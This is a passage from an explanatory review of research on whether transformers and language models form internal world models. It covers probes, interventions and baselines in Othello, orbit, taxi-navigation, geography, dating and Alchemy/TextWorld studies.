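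$$\text{R-IB} = P\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big]$$

R-IB is high when walks to the same room get the same label, and D-IB is high when walks to different rooms don't consistently share a label. After rescaling, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Network | Corridor R-IB | Corridor D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
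|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random starting weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on sequences | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), trained on sequences | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained transformer always chose a legal next step in the corridor, but it often gave different labels to walks that ended in the same room. The LSTM, which has to carry its state from step to step, did much better.

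The Othello scores are harder to interpret, because training on games improved neither of them but clearly helped with other tasks that depend on the board. After fine-tuning to judge which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on games was 95.6% accurate and the one that started from random weights was 75.4% accurate. The positions were also unusual, since Vafa and colleagues used only the first ten moves of games that reach one particular board, to stop a network from recognising a state merely by noticing that two games contain the same moves in a different order.

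Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the models group states by their legal next moves. In the corridor, that would mean merging the middle rooms. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, and all the other networks showed a gap in the same direction. When they fine-tuned a model to output whole boards, it often produced a wrong board that had the right set of legal moves. They suggest that such models recover just enough of the board to predict the next move. This claim concerns what carries over to new tasks, so it does not contradict the edits that changed single discs in Othello-GPT.

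### Orbits and the law of gravity

In the best-known experiment of the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They wanted to know whether it had only learned to predict orbits, as Kepler could, or had also learned the mechanics that Newton used to explain them.

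In Newton's account, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the force between a planet and its sun is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The transformer did badly on new tasks based on this state. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force, then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to find the law its predictions followed. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, including

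$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

None of the five formulas resembles Newton's law. The task was feasible, because the search for short formulas recovered the correct law every time from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true state and used the two most similar examples. The five formulas probably don't describe anything the transformer computes, since such a search returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple law. But their disagreement is good evidence that the transformer did not apply one law across the samples.

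Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the input format. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Each token started with a random vector, so even neighbouring positions had unrelated vectors. After training, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from its token's vector had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A circular orbit became a blurred cloud, making it hard to compute the distance $r$, let alone $1/r^2$.

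Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler data, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. They gave the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the input during training, which kept small errors from building up. The number of past positions the transformer could use affected what linear probes could recover from its activations. With 100 positions, the probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two, they reached about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to predict the next one with Newton's laws, because together they give the velocity.

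This suggests that a transformer with a long record may use a geometric model instead of a mechanical one. Transformers with longer records also predicted the orbits more accurately. As with black and white discs in Othello, a test for one description of the world can miss another that works well for prediction. But Liu and colleagues made no edits. In their data, the force depends only on the planet's current position, so a probe could find the force even if the transformer never used it to predict the motion.

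### Whether bad behaviour shows a missing model

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* objects to concluding from behaviour alone that a model lacks a robust world model, since a poor result might mean only that the test failed to bring out an ability the model has. It argues that anyone who makes this claim should either examine the model's internals or explain why the test fully elicits what the model can do.

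In one of the 2025 experiments, Vafa and colleagues gave three commercial language models 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the other positions. The prompt did not say that these numbers were forces. The predictions were mostly poor. But the models' training text surely contained Newton's law, so the models may just have failed to connect it with the numbers.

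Vafa and colleagues could reply that their fine-tuning is itself a form of elicitation, since it trains the model directly on a task for which the state would be useful. They also point out that when several descriptions of the state can be read from a network's activations, a standard probe cannot show which one the network uses. They could add that someone who relies on a model for directions needs it to handle detours, whatever its activations contain. And if critics could always ask for another attempt at elicitation, no amount of bad behaviour would count against the claim that a model has a world model.

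These answers support the claim that the taxi models do not behave as if they had one consistent map. They don't support the stronger claim that the models contain no such map, and 100 fine-tuning examples may be too few to reveal one. Researchers have since examined the internals of the random-walk taxi model.

### The map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a direction for each intersection by averaging the activations of rides passing through it and subtracting the overall average. At layer 18 of 48, these directions identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. A linear probe also predicted which intersection each legal move would lead to, with 89.2% accuracy for intersections left out of its training data, compared with 0.03% with shuffled labels.

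They then tested whether the model uses the map by changing the taxi's location in the model's activations. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, next to its destination, and another intersection T is next to the destination on a different side. They subtracted the direction for X from the activations and added the direction for T. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the move that leads from T to the destination, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% with the directions of random intersections.

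The model also keeps a running estimate of the taxi's location. When Beckmann and colleagues removed location information from earlier tokens, the accuracy of reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of about 30 moves. When they removed the directions for the earlier moves instead, accuracy was 99.0%. The model therefore doesn't recalculate the location from the whole route at each step, as a transformer in the corridor could.

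So the model has an accurate map and uses it, and yet its routes imply an impossible one. Beckmann and colleagues explain this by the way the intersections share space. The model has directions for 4,516 intersections, but its vectors have only 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation between the directions lies in 244 of them. The directions therefore overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose the true intersection has direction $u_i$ and the activation, after subtracting the overall average, is

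$$h = s\,u_i + n$$

where $s$ is the strength of the location signal and $n$ is everything else, at right angles to $u_i$. If all the directions have length 1 and $c$ is the cosine similarity between $u_i$ and another intersection's direction $u_j$, the wrong intersection gives the stronger reading when

$$u_j^\top n > s\,(1 - c)$$

When the signal is weak, a modest amount of noise can therefore put the taxi in the wrong place. With $s = 360$ and $c = 0.65$, the noise along $u_j$ must exceed 126 to do so, and halving $s$ halves that threshold.

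Most such errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. The model may mistake one intersection for another and still choose a legal turn, then recover its true location from the earlier tokens. This fits the grouping by legal moves that Vafa and colleagues reported in 2025, but here the grouped states remain distinct. In a smaller taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues tracked during training, the groups appeared first, and the individual intersections within them became distinct later.

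The routes used to draw the map were unusually hard. Their endpoints were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. The model reached 81% of the destinations and made an illegal move on 8.5% of the rides. More than half of the illegal moves came after at least 60 moves, with at least 20 still to go. Such positions made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in these, and the location signal is much weaker in them. A probe can be almost perfect on average and still not reveal this problem, because a small error rate adds up over a long ride, as it does over a chess game.

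Compression failures have a similar cause. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories that led to the same state. They read the correct shared intersection from both histories in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. When they kept the histories but moved the destination farther away, which lengthened the continuations, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The low scores reflected problems later in the ride, not a failure to recognise that the two histories had reached the same place.

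If a weak signal causes the errors, strengthening it should reduce them. Adding the direction for the correct intersection after every move raised the share of rides without illegal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%, success under adversarial detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the explanation, but many failures remain. Because the edit supplies the correct location from outside, it shows that later layers can use a good signal, but not that the model can reliably produce one.

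The other taxi models deserve less credit because their maps are poor as well as their behaviour. In the two trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The 2024 probe scores of 0.91 and 0.92 are averages over steps in test rides, so good results at busy intersections may have hidden poor results elsewhere.

Training on the next token may also do little to make a transformer keep a compact state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer can use attention to look up earlier tokens, so nothing forces it to summarise them in one vector. They add a second training goal, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current vector and the next token. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token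 Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training models to predict several tokens at once improves compression on the taxi routes.

A more accurate internal map can improve navigation only slightly. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller random-walk models, one with Teoh and colleagues' extra training goal and one without. The extra goal raised the accuracy of reading where streets lead from 81.9% to 94.8%, but success under detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%. Both models handled detours better than the large model, whose map was about as accurate, apparently because they tracked their location more reliably.

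## Places and dates in language models

The taxi models learned one city from millions of routes through it. Language models learn about places and dates from ordinary prose, which rarely gives coordinates, and they seldom have to produce any. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. Two reanalyses in 2026 examined how much of that map could be recovered from the names themselves or from the words that usually appear around them.

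### Probing names for coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark collected six sets of names, three with locations and three with dates. They ran each name through Llama-2 and recorded the residual stream at its last token. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights:

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

Each row of $A$ is the activation for one name, $Y$ holds the latitudes and longitudes or the dates, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives $R^2$ on names that were not used to train the probe, for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

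| Dataset | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines, by date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

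Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons did little better than linear ones, and sometimes did worse.

Changing the question in the prompt affected the scores less than adding noise did. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, nor did mentioning that a place was in the United States. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less.

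Gurnee and Tegmark also left whole types of entity out of the probe's training data, for example training it without natural landmarks and then testing it on them. They measured the results by proximity error, the share of the probe's predictions that are closer to a place's true location than the probe's prediction for that place. Random guessing scores 0.5. For world places in the largest model, leaving out types raised the error only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the model seems to represent cities and landmarks in the same format. The probe for release dates transferred less well between songs, films and books, with the error rising from 0.159 to 0.271.

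In "Language Models Represent Space and Time", Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn linear representations of space and time at several scales, and that these are "basic ingredients of a world model". They noted that such representations are not a dynamic causal model of the world, and they conjectured, but did not show, that a fuller causal model builds on them. They also warned that a probe might combine simpler features into coordinates that the model never uses.

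### Coordinates or country labels

Country membership is the most obvious of those simpler features. Suppose the activations contain a direction $u_c$ of length 1 for each country $c$, all at right angles to each other, and nothing else about location. Measure latitude from the average of the training data, and let $\ell_c$ be the average latitude of country $c$. A probe with the weights

$$w = \sum_c \ell_c\, u_c$$

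then returns $w^\top u_c = \ell_c$ for every place in that country. It would draw a respectable world map, but the model would have supplied only the countries, and the probe would have learned where they are from its labels.

A held-out group test can expose such a probe. If no French places appear in the training data, the probe has no weight along the direction for France, so it puts Paris and Marseille at the average location of the places it did see. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the proximity errors were:

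| Group left out | Error with the group in training | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century (historical figures) | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade (songs, films and books) | 0.105 | 0.122 |

The probes generally placed an unseen country in the right direction from the average but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model supplies the geographic directions while the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. The results rule out an explanation based on entirely unrelated country labels, but not one based on broader labels. If Laos shares a "Southeast Asia" feature with Thailand and Vietnam, a probe that has never seen Laos will still put it roughly in the right part of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of such features could explain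 their results.

For dates, leaving out a century barely matters. For New York, leaving out a borough brings the probe close to guessing.

### Reading locations from spelling

A place's name can also indicate where it is. "Iowa's Dallas County" contains the state, and many other names contain clues to the local language. Garg measured this effect by predicting coordinates and dates from the sequences of two to four letters in each name, without using a language model. The table compares this floor with the published probes. The last two columns use the headroom formula given earlier, with the ceiling set to 1.

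| Dataset | Spelling floor | 7B probe | 70B probe | Share of headroom, 7B | Share of headroom, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

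For places worldwide and in the United States, the probes explain 63 to 77% of what spelling does not. Llama-2 must be adding knowledge about the places, since a predictor that had seen only the training names could not get that knowledge from the letters.

New York City is different because the larger model's score is within the 95% interval for the floor, 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's is below it. Because the largest model improved most on this dataset, Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that sufficiently large models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. But a larger model may instead be better at using borough names and numbers in the text, and the probe scores give no reason to prefer the map explanation.

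The floor for songs, films and books is low partly because Gurnee and Tegmark kept all of each creator's works on the same side of the train-test split. A predictor therefore could not learn an artist's dates from one song and apply them to another.

### Geography in word associations

A baseline that uses only the spelling of a name misses the information in the words that appear near it. In 2009, long before Llama-2, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used such information to recover the relative locations of cities. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later did something similar for Middle-earth using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. In 2021, Bastien Liétard, Mostafa Abdou and Anders Søgaard found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings. Gurnee and Tegmark cited this literature but considered the earlier results weak and limited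 to a few hundred cities. They did not test static embeddings on their own much larger datasets.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) compared static word embeddings with language model activations for world places and historical figures. The simplest version replaces the activation for a name with the average of the static vectors for its words. With the original probe and data split, three sets of static embeddings reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz's own probes on Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 for places and 0.78 for year of death, close to the published figures.

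Some of the words that track location are easy to recognise. The vectors for place names in the east are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", those for names in the west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and those for names in the far south are closer to "dengue".

Averaged word vectors are at a disadvantage because they don't identify which place a name refers to, and the words in "Los Angeles" or "St. Peter's Basilica" have many other uses. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. The next table covers only places that have such a vector. The within-country correlation measures how well a probe orders places after subtracting each country's average.

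| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation, latitude / longitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 |
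| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 |

The article vectors match the $R^2$ of Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, and close most of the gap between averaged word vectors and Llama-2. For year of death, they reach 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2 on the same people. Once someone has identified the right place or person, fixed associations are enough to achieve most of the published accuracy.

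The baseline article vectors compare less well with the language models when error is measured as distance. Llama-2's typical error is less than a third of theirs, and Pythia's is about half, although Pythia and the article vectors have nearly the same $R^2$. Squared errors depend heavily on the worst misses, so $R^2$ can hide a large difference in typical error. The article vectors also start with an advantage, since a language model has to work out from the name which place it means. Barenholtz uses them to show what associations can do, not as a fair competitor.

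Article vectors aren't a floor in Garg's sense either, because they contain knowledge that another algorithm extracted from Wikipedia, whereas Garg's letters come from the input itself. They bear on where geographic information could have come from, not on whether it can be recovered from the name alone. Averaging Llama-2's own fixed token vectors over each name gave an $R^2$ of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, so most of the gain came from processing in the layers.

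### How co-occurrence produces a map

The way word vectors form helps explain why fixed associations between words allow a linear readout of coordinates. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict. Word-embedding methods in effect find vectors whose dot products reproduce the main patterns in this table. Suppose the association between two places depends only on the distance between them.

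As an invented example, take three towns, A, B and C, evenly spaced along a road. Each has an association of 1 with itself, neighbouring towns have ½, and the two end towns have ¼:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

After we subtract the average vector, the towns differ most along a direction that corresponds to the road, with A at 0.61, B at 0 and C at −0.61. A linear probe could read each town's position from this direction perfectly, although no positions appeared in the text and no network processed the names.

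With more places, the leading directions vary slowly across the whole region, and later ones vary in progressively shorter waves. A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate latitude or longitude. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error for evenly spaced places on an idealised two-dimensional map whose edges wrap around. The bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt r$, where $r$ is the number of directions the probe uses. Real places are not evenly spaced, but the researchers found similar slow variation across the 48 contiguous US states in word vectors, text embeddings and a language model's activations when they compared these with a model based only on distance.

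The pattern doesn't depend on a few sentences that state it directly. Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from Wikipedia's word statistics, and the vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order and nearly the right shape. Thousands of other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also seasonal, and how often they occur with each month preserves the circle. The researchers expect the same argument to apply to geography.

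This weakens the contrast between a map and a mass of word associations, because the associations can form something like a map. It also supports Li and colleagues' warning that such geography may not be learned in their sense. But we can't infer from a representation's origin how detailed it is or what the model does with it.

### Detail within countries and centuries

To measure how much of the score country membership could explain, Barenholtz built an oracle that uses each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training examples. Its $R^2$ is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model's in the comparison. Because coordinates vary much more between countries than within them, a score of 0.9 is not evidence of any detail finer than the country.

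The oracle puts Seattle and Miami at the same point. Llama-2-7B separates places within countries, but only weakly, with within-country correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude in the full test set. When Barenholtz replaced each of the probe's predictions with the average prediction for the correct country, $R^2$ for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. The variation in the probe's predictions within countries evidently added more error than it removed.

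One of Barenholtz's controls shows that Llama-2's activations contain more regional detail than the original probe recovered. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from country membership, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its overall $R^2$ was about zero, as expected, but the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. A probe fitted to the whole world presumably learns mainly to separate countries, because that reduces its error most, so the original low correlations are partly due to the probe.

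Static embeddings also contain some of this detail. When Barenholtz removed what averaged GloVe word vectors could linearly predict beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after removing random directions of the same total variance. Most of the ordering within countries therefore survived. The article vectors might account for more of it, but this control did not use them.

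The same objection is weaker for dates, because a century is a rounded date, whereas a country is a separate property from a coordinate. Reliably knowing the century in which each person died already gives a coarse timeline. Still, the true century alone predicts death dates with an $R^2$ of 1.00 to two decimal places, and no representation orders people well within a century. Llama-2-7B's median error was 95 years, so it could hardly put two people from the same century in order. It was more precise than GloVe, whose median error was 175 years, but the article vectors nearly match it.

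### Continents and periods left out

Barenholtz also held out larger groups than Gurnee and Tegmark had, training probes on four continents and testing them on the fifth. The probes failed on every representation. Llama-2-7B's $R^2$ fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than always predicting the average of the held-out places. The article vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68, respectively.

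These failures show that the probes had not found a universal pair of latitude and longitude directions. They are weaker evidence that the models lack a map, because many of the tests require extrapolation. A probe trained without the Americas has almost no training data from west of the Azores, and its median longitude error in the Americas was 152 degrees. If the activations contain waves like those Karkada and colleagues describe, a probe can add them up to a straight line over the regions in its training data, but the sum need not stay straight beyond those regions. Predicting latitude in Asia with a probe trained on the other continents is a fairer test, because those continents cover nearly the same range of latitudes. The median error in that test was 6.5 degrees, compared with 3 degrees for all places under a random split.

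The difference between interpolation and extrapolation is clearer for dates. Barenholtz divided the deaths into five periods of equal size and left out one at a time when training the probe. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2-7B's median error was 97 years, about the same as under a random split. It was 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest. If the activations held only unrelated labels for each century, a probe that had never seen the years 1600 to 1814 would have put those people near the average of the other periods, roughly two centuries or more too early. So the activations contain some of the order of the centuries. GloVe's median error for the same period was 183 years, which suggests that word associations contain a rougher version of that order.

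Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found the same limit with a method that has far less scope for memorisation. They took the vectors that commercial embedding models produce for whole texts and drew an axis from a few pairs of examples at opposite extremes. If $(p_i, q_i)$ are the pairs and $c$ is the vector for a new text, its score is the cosine similarity

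$$\cos\Big(c,\; \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\Big)$$

With only two pairs of places defining each axis, the scores correlated with true latitude at 0.80 and with true longitude at 0.94. Four places are too few to determine where each country lies, so the ordering must already be in the vectors. The method badly misplaced the Statue of Liberty, perhaps because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

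For daily news from 2020 to 2025, the axes could order days that fell between the examples used to define them, but could not reliably order days before or after them. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axes reflect how topics changed during a particular period more than a general sense of time.

### Neurons that track places and dates

None of these results shows that a language model uses the locations or dates that probes find. To look for evidence of use, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found some whose activity tracked location or date across every type of entity. They consider this very strong evidence that the model uses these features, because no one had trained the neurons to predict coordinates.

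A neuron that responds to location could still have little influence on the output, so interventions matter more than finding such neurons. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19" and fixed one time neuron in layer 19 at a range of values. This changed the predicted decade for a famous song, a film and a book. They compared the effect with that of nine other neurons in the same layer. The edit is simple and the predicted decade is a relevant output, but three examples are few. Also, a neuron that makes some decades more likely after "19" need not belong to a timeline that the model uses for other questions, such as which of two people was born first.

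They also set single neurons to zero and listed the Wikipedia passages where the next token became hardest to predict. For one space neuron, most of these passages were about climate, such as one giving the Köppen code for a tropical savanna. For another, many ended in "Europe", including a sentence about one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. Zeroing either of two time neurons hurt prediction most in passages about singles and albums, often at the title rather than at a date. The space neurons seem to help predict geographic text, but "tropical" and "in Europe" describe regions, so these effects fit broad labels at least as well as they fit coordinates.

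### Editing a city's location

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) directly edited the locations encoded in two smaller language models, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters and DeBERTa-v2 with 1.5 billion. They gave GPT-Neo the name of a city followed by "is located in the country of". At layer 12, they used gradient descent to adjust the activation of the city's last token until the coordinates decoded with a probe were closer to the true ones, or reversed the procedure to make them less accurate.

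Correcting the location raised the share of right answers by only 0.18 percentage points, while worsening it lowered the share by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues repeated the correction 100 times, and the gain was consistently above zero. They suggest that better coordinates helped little because the model was already close to its best.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses the experiment as an example of how researchers might show that a model relies on a correspondence between its activations and the layout of the world. The edit makes that correspondence closer or looser, and performance improves or worsens accordingly. But the large effect comes from making it looser, which is the less informative half of the experiment. An edit of eighty steps away from the correct coordinates may do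 general damage, as large erasures did in amnesic probing. If it does, a wrong answer isn't evidence about location in particular.

A targeted edit would be more convincing, and Chen and colleagues tried one in a related setting. They trained a classifier to name a city's country from the last layer, then edited an earlier layer to move Tokyo towards Buenos Aires's coordinates. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as expected from a shared layout. But the top answer didn't change, whereas similar edits to the taxi's location nearly always changed the model's move.

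Their own comparison of distances also suggests that GPT-Neo's activations match real geography only loosely. For each country, they ranked the other countries by real distance and by distance in the activations. The average rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones) was about 0.2.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a larger set of edits. It is a benchmark for changing one fact about an entity while leaving the others alone, and it includes 3,552 cities with their country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The study used interchange interventions in Llama-2-7B, which copy part of the model's internal representation of one city into that of another. If the copied part encodes only the continent, copying it from Tokyo to Paris should make the model complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" but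 still give French as the language of Paris.

Huang and colleagues' best method extended distributed alignment search so that each subspace also had to preserve the other attributes. It separated most attributes of cities fairly well, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. They do not list country and latitude among the inseparable pairs, which suggests that the model doesn't derive one entirely from the other. This mildly supports the claim that the model has an internal map. But they chose each subspace by its effect on the output, which carries the risks described earlier. A model can also answer a question about latitude by recalling a number, much as it recalls a population, without using that number to work out what is nearby. *MIB* (2025), a wider benchmark, includes a successor to *RAVEL*'s test on cities, but it keeps only country, continent and language, so it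 doesn't test coordinates.

### An edit that would separate a map from a country label

Probes find more in Llama-2 than which country a place is in. Its activations order places within countries to a moderate degree, and they put unseen countries in roughly the right direction. This justifies the word "map" if it means a blurred layout that a linear probe can recover, though even that lacks support for New York City. There is not yet evidence that the model uses such a layout to answer questions about position, because every edit so far has been tested only on questions about a country, a region or a stored fact. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the underlying form is a hierarchical mesh, in which each location is represented relative to reference points at several scales. That would be coarser than a pair of coordinates but much finer than a list of countries.

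Barenholtz recommends tests in which location and vocabulary conflict, such as describing a place as being somewhere its name would not suggest. The most direct test of whether a model uses its representation of location is to change a city's represented position but not its country, then ask a question that depends on position. Lille and Narbonne lie on almost the same meridian at opposite ends of France. A researcher could subtract each country's average activation, fit a north–south direction on cities outside France, and use it to shift Lille's representation south toward Narbonne in steps. At each step, the researcher would ask the model whether Lille is closer to Brussels or Barcelona.

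If the model uses only a country label, its answer should not change as the city moves within France. If it uses the city's position, the answer should switch from Brussels to Barcelona, while its answers about the country and currency should stay the same. A change of the same size in a random direction should not cause the switch.

The point at which the answer switches also matters, because an edit that merely made Lille seem more Mediterranean might favour Barcelona too. On a map, the distances to Brussels and Barcelona are equal near Vichy. If Paris replaced Brussels in the question, the switch should come about 100 km further south. A researcher can calculate both points before making the edit. If the model's answers changed near the calculated points for many cities and many pairs of destinations, vocabulary alone would be a poor explanation.

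## Situations described in templates, stories and translations

A text can also describe a situation that appears nowhere in a model's training data, such as two invented people, one of whom lives in Italy. The model has to work out from the text which one does, because neither a stored fact nor a static word embedding of "Italy" gives the answer. Researchers can then retell the same situation as a list of plain sentences, a short story or a Spanish translation and check whether a probe still decodes it correctly. These retellings change more than renaming the squares in Othello does, because a new genre also alters the grammar, the length and often the order of events.

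### Beakers and rooms

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed BART and T5, language models in which an encoder reads the whole text before a decoder writes a continuation. They used Alchemy texts, which list the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then give instructions for draining, pouring and mixing them. They also used TextWorld transcripts, which follow a player through rooms with doors, chests and keys. If a chest holds only a key and the player takes it, the chest is then empty, although this isn't written in the transcript.

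For Alchemy, the probe compares the vector for a candidate statement, such as "the first beaker has 1 red", with the average vector of the words that describe that beaker at the start of the text, both from the same encoder. The encoder reads in both directions, so the vectors for these opening words can reflect later instructions. The probe uses a linear map and a dot product to select the statement that best fits the beaker's final state. The table shows the percentage of cases in which everything predicted about an object (or pair of objects) was right.

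| Source of the prediction | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| BART, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Best network without pretraining, fine-tuned | 62.8 | 81.2 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

Most of the advantage comes from pretraining on ordinary text. T5 closes 30% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score in Alchemy and 83% in TextWorld, where the baseline is the best score from an untrained network or a simple guess. Complete states are much harder to recover. The T5 probe got every beaker right in 14.3% of Alchemy texts and every fact right in 53.8% of TextWorld transcripts.

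Shared words explain only part of this. In Alchemy, a true statement repeats the opening description only if the beaker hasn't changed, and the predictor that assumes no change does worse than the probe. In TextWorld, "You close the chest" shares words with "the chest is closed", but only about half of the actions overlap with any statement like this. Li, Nye and Andreas did not test a predictor that uses a few rules of thumb, such as treating a beaker as empty after an instruction to drain it. Such a predictor would probably set a higher baseline.

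Another test tried to read each object's state from words about a different object. In Alchemy, a probe on another beaker's description did barely better than guessing the most frequent state. In TextWorld, switching to the mentions of a different object lowered T5's score only from 94.6% to 93.2%. The TextWorld state may be spread across the transcript, or the probe may rely partly on regularities of the games, so the TextWorld score is harder to interpret than the Alchemy score, even though it is higher.

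The edit experiment used pairs of Alchemy texts that began with the same beakers. One text then described emptying the first beaker, and the other described emptying the second. Li, Nye and Andreas took the encoder's output for the first text and replaced the vectors describing the second beaker with those from the second text. If the vectors hold the state, this mixture should represent both beakers as empty. T5's continuations fitted that situation 37.9% and 29.1% of the time for the two original texts, and 75.4% of the time for the mixture. For BART, the figures were 20.4% and 16.1% for the original texts and 57.7% for the mixture.

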